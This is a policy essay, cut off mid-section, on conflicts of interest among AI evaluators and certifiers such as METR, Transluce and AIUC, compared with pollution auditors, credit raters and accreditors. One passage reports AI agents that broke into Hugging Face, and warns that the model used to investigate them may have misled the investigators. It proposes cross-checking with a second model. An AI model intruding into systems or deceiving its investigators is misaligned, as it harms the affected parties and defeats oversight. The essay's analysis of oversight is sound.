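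In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible on both commercial and safety grounds, but the public cannot verify it.

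METR limited the harm from Anthropic's redactions by negotiating the right to say that they had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than redacting without telling readers, because they know which conclusions they have to trust METR on.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that depends on a developer can evidently still contradict it, though outsiders can't know how many disagreements, if any, METR chose not to raise.

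The redaction terms at Anthropic and OpenAI are similar, but the assessments differ in size and scope. Apollo's six people will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI if they work full time for four months, compared with about 28 for METR at Anthropic. But METR examined research across the whole company, while Apollo says it has access to part of one model's training. Extra staff will not help Apollo much if the evidence it needs lies outside that part.

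### Free credits and family ties

METR's inquiry into the agents that broke into Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which cites TIME. METR had planned two days of work but needed six. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

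The credits gave METR little reason to write a favorable report, because METR could not pay salaries with them and they probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. But without them METR would have had to find $400,000 or read far fewer messages. The choice of model to read the messages is a bigger problem. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. An evaluator in this position can run a different model, preferably one it can download and control, on a random sample of the messages and check whether the two models' findings agree. People should also read some of the sample.

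Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

That answer deals with the board seat itself, but companies usually discuss such appointments for some time before announcing them. If Christiano and OpenAI were already in talks during the investigation, the investigator's family had an interest in good relations with OpenAI while METR was writing its report. METR could settle the question by disclosing when the talks began and when the investigator learned of them.

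None of this is evidence that METR softened its findings. METR's conflict policy has a good test for such ties. Under it, staff should write down the details of a potential conflict and ask whether publishing them would make "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" trust the assessment materially less.

### How evaluators define their own independence

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the closest thing evaluators have to common rules on these questions. The Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further. More than 100 people signed it in September 2026, including the heads of Transluce, Fathom and FAR.AI and a co-founder of AIUC, all in a personal capacity.

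Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer (the "system provider") "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer's subsidiary would fail this test. It is less clear whether a developer exercises control when it approves the evaluator's staff, as OpenAI does with Transluce.

A developer can pay an evaluator without controlling it, so section 2.2 does not rule out an ordinary fee. The letter is more specific and says embedded evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings, and should have no other significant commercial business with a leading developer.

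Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The third item covers shareholdings, and the fifth covers anyone working on the evaluation who "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

**Editorial freedom.** The letter asks for full editorial control and the public release of findings and evidence. A developer could request redactions for a limited time to protect critical intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security or public safety.

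The agreements at OpenAI fall short of the letter in several ways.

| The letter's condition | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Transluce controls its text, except for redactions and the ban on results about internal-only models |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations with different subjects |
| Redactions limited in time and to a short list of reasons | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information |
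| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter two months before Transluce announced these terms. Transluce has been open about the gap, calls the pilot a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Its acceptance of the terms still shows how little bargaining power evaluators have, including the one that chairs the forum. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under, so a mention of AEF-1 in the report does not prove that it had all the access it wanted.

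Evaluators wrote AEF-1, the standard for their own independence. They gain from demanding wide access to developers' systems, but strict rules about their own past jobs and donors would leave them with fewer staff and less money. ANSI's balance rule would not allow a safety committee made up mostly of evaluators. That rule does not bind the forum, but an agency that wanted to adopt AEF-1 should first ask people outside the field to review the standard's conflict-of-interest rules.

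### Joe Bak-Coleman's objections

One outsider has already done so. In November 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's twelve member organisations share donors and staff with the AI industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between all three. He asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

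People involved in the forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then examined its clauses and found large gaps. Bak-Coleman found no sign that the standard, which is about 19 pages long, drew on the extensive research on conflicts of interest in other fields. About a third of the standard's 39 references are to its authors' own work.

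The first objection is that the word "simultaneously" allows an evaluator who left OpenAI last month, or who has a job offer from it, to truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was credited in METR's report on the four developers. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the researcher's former job. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to OpenAI's own safety document on the same model.

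Bak-Coleman also found that one of METR's evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic during the assessment there. METR correctly answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The checklist did not cover job talks, but METR reported the conflict in the disclosures it published with its assessment, which is where Bak-Coleman learned of it. The example is better evidence for changing the question than for accusing METR of concealment.

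Disclosure may still not be enough when someone working on an assessment is discussing a job with the company being evaluated. The evaluator could follow the rule for US officials and take that person off the assessment, or at least give them no say in its conclusions. Either rule would be easy to add to AEF-1, along with a question about jobs and consulting in the past four years.

Bak-Coleman's second objection is that section 2.2 bars control of an evaluator by the developer under evaluation but not by that developer's competitors. Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI, and the standard would require only that the evaluator disclose the shareholding. Two American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

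Goodfire, for example, received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require disclosure but would not forbid the work. Small shareholders usually have little control over a company, and Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any over Goodfire.

Goodfire's ties could push it in opposite directions. Anthropic might gain if Goodfire found serious faults in OpenAI's models, while Goodfire has reason to please OpenAI as a partner and possible buyer. These incentives may not cancel out. Confidentiality is also at risk, because Goodfire will see inside OpenAI's models and investors often receive information about a company's business. OpenAI can protect its secrets by contract, but the public has no similar protection against a biased finding. The public has less at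 stake, however, as long as Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own engineers.

The forum's letter partly closes this gap by saying that embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which would rule out a competitor as well as the developer under evaluation. The letter does not set a percentage at which a stake counts as ownership, so it is unclear whether a minority stake would.

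Some of Bak-Coleman's other objections are harder to answer. One is that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. METR's account of its own study supports this, since METR made concessions to the companies to preserve its relationships with them. No checklist can remove the incentive to make such concessions while access remains voluntary. The objection to shared donors has less evidence, because Bak-Coleman documents the connections but does not identify any finding that those connections changed. Bak-Coleman argues that public trust depends on the structure, whatever individuals intend. Readers can apply METR's "reasonable person" test here too, and may reach different answers for different evaluators.

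### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether dependence changes an auditor's reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, while another 240 kept the old one.

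Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements to see whether the auditors had told the truth. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

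The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants differed from one another). This was a modest fall, and most of it came from the worst polluters. The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checks together, so their results do not show how much each change would achieve alone.

The study gives a good reason not to let an evaluator's honesty settle questions about its funding, but its remedy is harder to apply to AI. The regulator could make a plant admit an auditor it had not chosen, while an AI developer in a voluntary scheme can refuse one. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same job, and a second engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chimney. Few organisations can assess a leading AI model, and two good evaluators may disagree about what counts as deception.

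Changing who pays would also leave much of the problem in place. METR and Transluce already take no fees for their embedded work, and they still accept the developer's limits on access and publication. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes pooled funding, which would do more for evaluators that depend on developers' fees. Random checks would transfer better to AI evaluation. A developer could let a second evaluator examine a sample of the same model transcripts without telling the first evaluator which transcripts were chosen.

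### Credit ratings paid for by the seller

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could hire another. Many investors, including pension funds, could buy only highly rated securities, so banks needed high ratings to sell to them.

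*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the majority of a US commission of inquiry, found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities. Moody's revenue from rating such complex products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. A separate US Senate subcommittee report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), found that rating agencies eventually cut more than 90% of the top ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk, the grade for risky debt.

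The commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings and the agencies' drive for market share, along with faulty computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight. House prices fell nationwide, which the models had treated as very unlikely. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake, so the failed ratings do not isolate the effect of payment. The Gujarat experiment comes closer to doing that.

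AI evaluators resemble rating agencies when a developer chooses and pays them and needs a good result to sell its product. The auditors whom the six companies must hire under the White House accord nearly fit this description. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that outside assessments of AI still come from evaluators the companies select. METR and Transluce resemble rating agencies less, because they take no fees and issue no grade that a developer needs to sell a model.

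METR's offer to let developers withdraw silently is a closer parallel to the problems at credit rating agencies than its funding is. A bank could ask an agency what rating to expect and, if it disliked the answer, drop the agency before any rating became public. Under METR's spring terms, a developer could likewise have withdrawn after seeing what the evaluation was likely to find. An evaluator can prevent this by naming the participants before it begins and reporting any withdrawal.

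Relying on the developer for evidence is a worse problem in AI than in either precedent. Rating agencies relied on banks for loan information, but a determined outsider could look up house prices and missed payments, and losses exposed the bad ratings within a few years. Gujarat's regulator could send its own engineers. An outsider has no comparable way to examine an unreleased AI model, and a hidden flaw may cause no visible harm for a long time.

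A law can give that access to someone the developer did not choose. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the Union, and the alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. According to The Next Web, the panel began work on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, and a third of them can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. An evaluator backed by such powers could publish a harsh report without losing access to the developer's next model.

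## Separate writing the rules from selling under them

An evaluator that takes no fees from developers may still profit from the standard it applies. If it wrote the standard, or sells advice on how to meet it, every company that adopts the standard is a possible customer.

A standard involves up to five jobs: writing it, advising companies on how to meet it, assessing whether they have, accrediting the assessors, and possibly insuring against the harm that remains. One organisation can do several of these jobs honestly, but each pair creates a different conflict of interest.

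| Functions combined | What the combination puts at risk |
|---|---|
| Writing and advising | The author can leave the standard hard to follow and sell explanations, or sell early knowledge of the next edition |
| Writing and assessing | The author can require a test that only it can run, or read a clause generously to keep a customer |
| Writing and accrediting | The author can shut out assessors who criticise the standard or also work under a rival one |
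| Writing and insuring | The standard can concentrate on harms that lead to claims and neglect those the policy excludes |
| Advising and assessing | The assessor marks its own work, and companies buy advice in the hope of an easier pass |
| Advising and accrediting | Assessors buy training or advice in the hope of approval |
| Advising and insuring | The insurer can recommend controls that cut its claims more than the client's risk |
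| Assessing and accrediting | Nobody independent checks the assessor, which can also keep out competitors |
| Assessing and insuring | The assessor can pass a risky client to win the premium, or hide a fault it missed to avoid a claim |
| Accrediting and insuring | The insurer can favour assessors who bring it customers |

The conflict of interest is mildest when a company both advises and insures a client, because both gain when the advice prevents a loss. The most dangerous combination is advising and assessing, because a fault the assessor finds may be in a colleague's work.

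Organisations often write standards and also assess compliance with them without scandal. BSI, Britain's national standards body, publishes the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and also sells certification under it. But an international committee wrote the text, and separate bodies in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands accredit BSI's certification work. Anyone judging such a combination of roles should therefore look at who controls the other functions, such as accreditation.

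### What the ISO rules forbid

The ISO/IEC 17000 family of international standards, which covers organisations that test, certify and accredit, is strictest about consultancy. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers of management systems, and any company they control, from selling consultancy on management systems to anybody. ISO/IEC 17065 bars certifiers of products and services from giving consultancy to their clients.

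Consultancy here means taking part in the client's work. Suppose a certifier finds that a company's AI agent reveals customers' card numbers. The certifier may report the leak, explain which requirement the agent failed and test the repaired version, but it may not choose or help install the filter that fixes the leak. The certifier may also teach a public course on the standard if the course gives only general information.

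The waiting periods deal with advice that someone has already given:

- If a client received consultancy from a firm related to the certifier, the usual remedy under ISO/IEC 17021-1 is that the certifier waits at least two years after the advice ended before certifying the client's system.
- The same two years apply if the certifier carried out the client's internal audits.
- A person who advised the client should stay out of its certification for two years, even if that person has since changed employers.
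- ISO/IEC 17065 lets a product certifier set the period for its own staff, and notes that two years is common.

ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditors from selling consultancy or doing the kind of assessment they accredit others to do. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is described by BSI as the first international standard for bodies that audit AI management systems. It adds competence requirements to the general rules.

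None of these standards stops a certifier from writing the rules it certifies against. ISO/IEC 17067, the guide to product certification schemes, allows a certifier to own its scheme. Nor do the standards specifically ban certifiers from selling insurance, though a certifier must identify and deal with any financial interest that threatens its impartiality. The standards bind only organisations that seek accreditation or whose customers or regulators require it.

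### AIUC performs all five functions

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) gives advice as well as writing rules, assessing, accrediting and insuring, so all ten pairs in the table are relevant to it.

The ISO rules would most clearly forbid AIUC's advice to clients. AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, described this advice in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host had invested in AIUC. Before signing a contract, AIUC compares the client's safeguards with the standard, row by row. Its first round of attacks sometimes succeeds as often as 25% of the time. AIUC then helps the client add filters or monitoring and tests again, and Kvist said the failure rate often drops by 90%. One early client had only two or three employees, and Dattani said AIUC had to work with it in a "much more hands-on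 way" to put the required measures in place.

This help probably makes the products safer, and a start-up with three employees may have nobody else to ask. But the 90% figure comes from the firm that chose the attacks, helped with the repairs and sold the certificate. The podcast's host also cited research in which human attackers got past every defence they tried. A client can fix the weaknesses found in the first round and still be open to attacks that nobody has tried yet. Kvist answered that AIUC repeats its tests every quarter and adds new attacks, and that deciding when to stop is a judgement call. All security testing involves that judgement, but a firm with a fee at stake is badly placed to make it alone.

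Outside auditors, including BSI and the American firm Schellman, examine the client's policies and controls. Schellman lists "certification guidance" among its services under the arrangement. This may mean only explaining the process, which the ISO rules allow. Sensiba, another American firm, has provisional accreditation and says auditors must review an agent's code, settings and logs. These are established firms with reputations to protect. But BSI's three accreditations are for ISO/IEC 42001, and the auditors answer to AIUC for AIUC-1.

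Companies seeking the certificate pay AIUC a yearly fee. Kvist broadly confirmed the podcast host's guess that prices run from five figures into six, depending on the product. Companies being certified also help revise the standard, as do Gray Swan and other sellers of safeguards. Dattani said Anthropic's deputy head of information security was "deeply involved" too. These contributors know how agents fail, but a buyer would want to know which of them proposed a requirement that their own products satisfy.

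AIUC has been fairly open about some of this. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, it described its own roles and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". It also wrote that a certificate does not show that an agent is safe in a particular bank's systems.

### When an insurer wants an accurate standard

AIUC's founders answer the comparison with credit-rating agencies by saying that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game", which Moody's lacked. They say it also discourages pointless controls, because nobody would buy insurance that required them. Kvist draws a comparison with car insurance, where a driver pays less for a car with airbags (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

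This is a good argument for an insurer that pays claims itself, which AIUC does not do. It set out to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers supply the money. Dattani said those insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so large losses would leave it with little or nothing. In August 2026 the coding platform Lovable received an AIUC-1 certificate with insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of insurers share risks. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, argues that the arrangement creates accountability because someone must be willing to lose money if the controls fail. However, most of that money belongs to the insurers at Lloyd's rather than to AIUC.

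Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC charges a client $100,000 for certification, the client pays a premium of $50,000, and AIUC receives 20% of the profit on its policies. If *F* is the fee, *P* the premium, *s* AIUC's share and *L* the client's expected claims, AIUC gains *F* + *s*(*P* − *L*) from certifying the client. This gain is positive as long as *L* is below *P* + *F*/*s*, which is $550,000. An insurer that paid every claim and charged no certification fee would lose money once expected claims passed $50,000, one-eleventh of that amount.

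The example leaves out AIUC's costs and the chance that its insurers would leave. Kvist said AIUC would go out of business if they left. The insurers would soon notice frequent claims, but expected claims of $550,000 a year could also come from a one-in-twenty chance each year of an $11 million loss, in which case they would see nothing wrong in nineteen years out of twenty.

The incentive is even weaker if AIUC earns money on policies that lose money. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says that AIUC keeps a commission on premiums, with a possible bonus when claims are low. Mindgard sells testing for AI agents and relies on unnamed media reports, so a buyer should ask AIUC for the actual terms.

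Even an insurer that paid all the claims would care only about harm the policy covers. If a policy pays up to $10 million, an accident that does $500 million of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $10 million. Kvist accepts that private insurers may be unable to carry the largest AI risks and points to American nuclear power, where operators must buy insurance but the law caps their liability. He also says that nobody yet knows how likely the largest losses are. An insurer's incentives are therefore little help in judging whether an agent could help someone make a biological weapon.

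To AIUC's credit, AIUC-1 includes some requirements on harm to society, and Kvist said AIUC kept a check on whether an agent would help with large cyberattacks, even though some might think it excessive for a single buyer. But according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. These are also the areas where an insurer is least likely to receive a claim that exposes a mistake.

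Insurers have other ways to protect themselves, such as charging more or refusing cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. AIUC can fairly say it is filling the gap those insurers left. But most of the industry has so far responded to AI risk by avoiding it, which does nothing to improve a standard.

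The insurance argument is strongest for small, frequent losses, such as those from a chatbot promising refunds that a company doesn't offer. Claims arrive quickly, and AIUC can add a test for whatever went wrong. Rare disasters produce few claims, so a buyer has to judge AIUC-1 by the quality of its tests.

### AIUC's donation to AVERI

AIUC also gives money to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of AI developers. Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded AVERI after leaving OpenAI. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Brundage told Kahn that AIUC gave because it sees the value of audits in "checking compliance with the standards that they're writing".

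In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names the donors and says that none provides a majority of the money, but does not give the size of AIUC's gift. AVERI says it does not want to become an audit business, although it plans some pilot audits. Its staff helped write AEF-1, and it is interested in policies such as insurance pricing that takes audits into account, which would benefit AIUC greatly. AVERI may favor this idea on its merits, but it should mention the donation when recommending the idea to a legislator.

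The two organisations do not appear to share staff. None of the employees, directors and advisers whom Brundage lists founded AIUC or contributed to its submission to the Financial Stability Board. The two have worked together on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AIUC employees helped write. Other donors are closer to AVERI. Halcyon Futures founder Mike McCormick sits on AVERI's board, and Fathom co-founder Bri Treece advises it. AIUC's closer personal ties are with developers and evaluators, as Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic and Dattani was METR's chief operating officer.

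### The Joint Commission and its consultants

The Joint Commission, a non-profit, writes standards for American hospitals and sends surveyors to check whether hospitals meet them. Its accreditation normally satisfies the conditions for payment under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, so hospitals have a strong reason to want it. The commission also controls an affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, which sells hospitals advice and training.

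The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed this relationship in December 2006. It found that the commission had a substantial role in governing the affiliate. Since 1987 the two had kept a "firewall", policies meant to stop their staff from sharing information about particular hospitals, and they had begun strengthening it in 2003. The GAO advised them to keep checking that it worked. In 2008 Congress removed the commission's special status in Medicare law, so it had to apply for approval like its competitors, but took no action on the consulting business.

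The agency that runs Medicare returned to the subject in 2018 and asked for comments. In February 2024 it proposed to bar accreditors and their affiliates from selling advice to a hospital before its first survey, or in the 12 months before a later one. More than a year later, it had not made the ban final. The proposed ban is milder than ISO/IEC 17021-1, which would bar the commission from owning an affiliate that sells such advice.

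The firewall may well stop surveyors from learning which hospitals bought advice, but the commission still controls a business whose sales depend on hospitals' fear of failing its surveys. Whether this has weakened the surveys is unknown. In 2004 the GAO reported on a sample of 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had checked again. The inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the commission's surveyors had missed such deficiencies at 123 of the 157. That is a poor record, but the GAO did not compare hospitals that had bought advice with those that had not. Medicare could learn more from that comparison than from further descriptions of the firewall.

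### Paid partnerships at the Pentagon's accreditor

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires many defence contractors to prove that they protect sensitive information. In 2020 the Pentagon relied on a new non-profit, the CMMC Accreditation Body, to approve assessors, but gave it no money. That September the body advertised partnerships costing up to $500,000. Critics called this "pay to play", because firms that hoped to sell assessments or advice could pay the organisation that would decide whether to approve them. The body withdrew the offer within days, and its chairman and another director left the board.

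The Pentagon then tightened its control. In November 2020 it signed a contract with the body that replaced their earlier memorandum and required compliance with ISO/IEC 17011. The body later moved the training and certification of individual assessors into a separate organisation. The Pentagon's final rule of October 2024 bars people from assessing a company they helped prepare for a CMMC assessment in the previous three years, a year longer than the usual ISO period.

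These changes dealt with the original complaint, since nobody can now buy that kind of partnership. Another advantage over AIUC-1 is that most of CMMC's security requirements come from NIST, which sells no assessments. But the changes took four years, and the Pentagon only began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025. In January 2025 its inspector general found that officials had not properly checked whether approved assessors met all the requirements. It is too early to say whether the assessments are honest.

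The 2020 offer was a foolish way to raise money, but the body needed money before it had any assessors to charge. A government that asks a private group to accredit AI evaluators without paying for the work can expect the same problem.

### Underwriters Laboratories

AIUC's founders cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as proof that insurers can produce good safety standards. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded UL in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, after inspecting the wiring at the city's World's Fair. UL tested electrical goods, wrote standards for them and put its label on those that passed. Within a few decades, manufacturers' fees had replaced the insurers' money.

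The history supports part of AIUC's case. Insurers had seen which products caused fires and had good reason to pay for safer ones. But UL did not sell insurance. The insurers who relied on its label earned no fee for granting it, and could stop trusting it if labelled products kept causing fires. At AIUC, the firm that advises the insurers on risk also earns the certification fee.

For more than a century, UL both wrote standards and tested products. Federal workplace safety rules used to name UL and one other laboratory as acceptable testers of many products. MET Laboratories, a smaller competitor, went to court, and in 1988 the government made the first important change by opening the work to any laboratory it recognised as competent and independent. Other laboratories now certify products against UL's standards. This largely solved the problem of a standards author requiring a test that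 only it may run, while still allowing UL to write standards and test products.

UL separated the two jobs later and less completely. In 2012 it moved its commercial testing into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions. A non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, writes the standards. When UL Solutions went public in 2024, the non-profit sold some of its shares but kept most. The two have separate staff and duties, but the non-profit still gains financially when UL Solutions sells more tests.

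That interest has not always decided the outcome. The proposals for automatic protection on table saws failed even though a new requirement would have given UL more products to test. The standards committee included manufacturers who would have had to redesign their saws, and UL could not overrule them.

AIUC could adopt the 1988 remedy and keep its insurance business. It already lets outside firms audit its clients' controls, and it could also let competing laboratories run the attacks on those clients' agents.

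## Choose safeguards and check that they hold

Letting competing laboratories run a standard's tests addresses the conflict of interest that arises when the standard's author is also its only tester. Other conflicts need other safeguards. The table lists nine, roughly from the cheapest and weakest to the most expensive and strongest, though a cheap safeguard that somebody enforces can do more good than an expensive one that nobody checks.

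| Safeguard | Main cost | Conflict it addresses | How people get round it | Sign of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time | Interests that others don't know about | They fill in the form vaguely or leave out past jobs | A journalist finds a tie before the agency does |
| Recusal | One expert's view on one decision | An interest in a single decision | A member skips the vote after writing the clause | Minutes show the member arguing for the clause |
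| Advice without a vote | Help with exact wording | An interest in many clauses | An ally proposes the firm's text | The firm's phrases appear under another name |
| Internal separation | Duplicate staff and managers | Two businesses in one firm | One manager sets pay on both sides | Clients who buy advice pass more often |
| Cooling-off period | Fewer recruits | Past and future jobs | The person works as a consultant while waiting | Job moves cluster just after the period ends |
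| Limit on revenue from one client | Lost business | Dependence on that client | The client pays through an affiliate or in free computing | Free credits rise as fees fall |
| Pooled funding | A levy and a board | Dependence on developers' fees | Developers lobby for seats on the board | Critical evaluators lose their funding |
| Assignment by a third party | Less choice for the developer | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | The developer rejects names until it likes one | Many refusals with few reasons |
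| Public evaluators | Salaries, computing and legal powers | Any commercial interest in the result | Ministers delay or soften reports | Finished reports stay unpublished |

An agency can start with the conflicts of interest it has found and choose the least burdensome safeguard that would change the firm's incentives or give the decision to someone else.

Recusal often comes too late, because a committee member who sits out the vote on a clause may have spent months writing it. Recusal should therefore begin when drafting does. If a firm has an interest in most of the clauses, its employee would have to keep leaving, so it is simpler to hear the firm as a witness than to give the employee a seat on the committee.

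### Disclosure can make advice worse

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. Each participant received a suggestion from an adviser who could study the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimate was high, and the researchers told only some of the participants about this conflict.

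Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 when it was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who didn't know, while their advisers earned more.

The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say, and that they may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Their 2011 follow-up found that people judged biased advice to be less unethical after a disclosure, which supported the second explanation.

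These participants were amateurs guessing about coins for small sums, whereas members of a standards committee can check a claim and will remember who misled them. But an official who reads an evaluator's report on an unreleased model is in much the same position as the estimators, because the official hasn't seen the evidence the evaluator saw.

Later experiments suggest how to make disclosure work better. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice after a disclosure, even though they trusted it less, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. The agency, rather than the firm, should therefore tell the committee about the firm's interests, and it should let members discuss the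 firm's advice after the firm's employees have left.

Requiring disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. An evaluator that must publish its client list may turn down a client that would create a conflict, but only if the requirement exists before it signs the contract.

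These safeguards don't help if the agency doesn't know about the interest. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the United Nations acknowledged conflicts on its AI panel after a newspaper investigated the panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency can look for such links before it appoints anyone by searching the company registers and lists of charitable grants that a reporter would use.

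### Waiting periods and limits on income

Cooling-off periods can cover jobs held before an audit and jobs taken after it. California's AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors, originally had both. The March 2026 text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. That clause expressly overrode the state's general ban on contracts that stop people from changing jobs. The clause was meant to prevent collusion, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

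The legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill. The enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars a person from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company while taking part in its audit. Talks can begin the day after the audit ends. An informal understanding reached earlier would break the law but be very hard to prove.

A 12-month ban would lead some people to refuse to work as auditors, in a field that already has few qualified people. American law on company accounts has a better rule. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. The person can still take the job, but the company then has to find another auditor. A legislature could apply the same rule when a developer hires the head of an audit team.

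Accounting also has a limit on income from one client. Under EU rules, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must discuss the risk with the company's audit committee. If this continues, the committee decides whether the firm may keep auditing the company, for at most two more years. The invented firm in the earlier example gets an average of 30% of its revenue from each of two developers, twice that threshold.

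Most AI evaluators that charge fees could not meet a 15% limit today. If an evaluator's only clients were six developers, at least one of them would supply a sixth (16.7%) or more of its income. An agency could begin with a limit of 30% and lower it as the market grows. It should count free computing at its list price and treat a developer and its affiliates as one client.

### A fund that developers pay into

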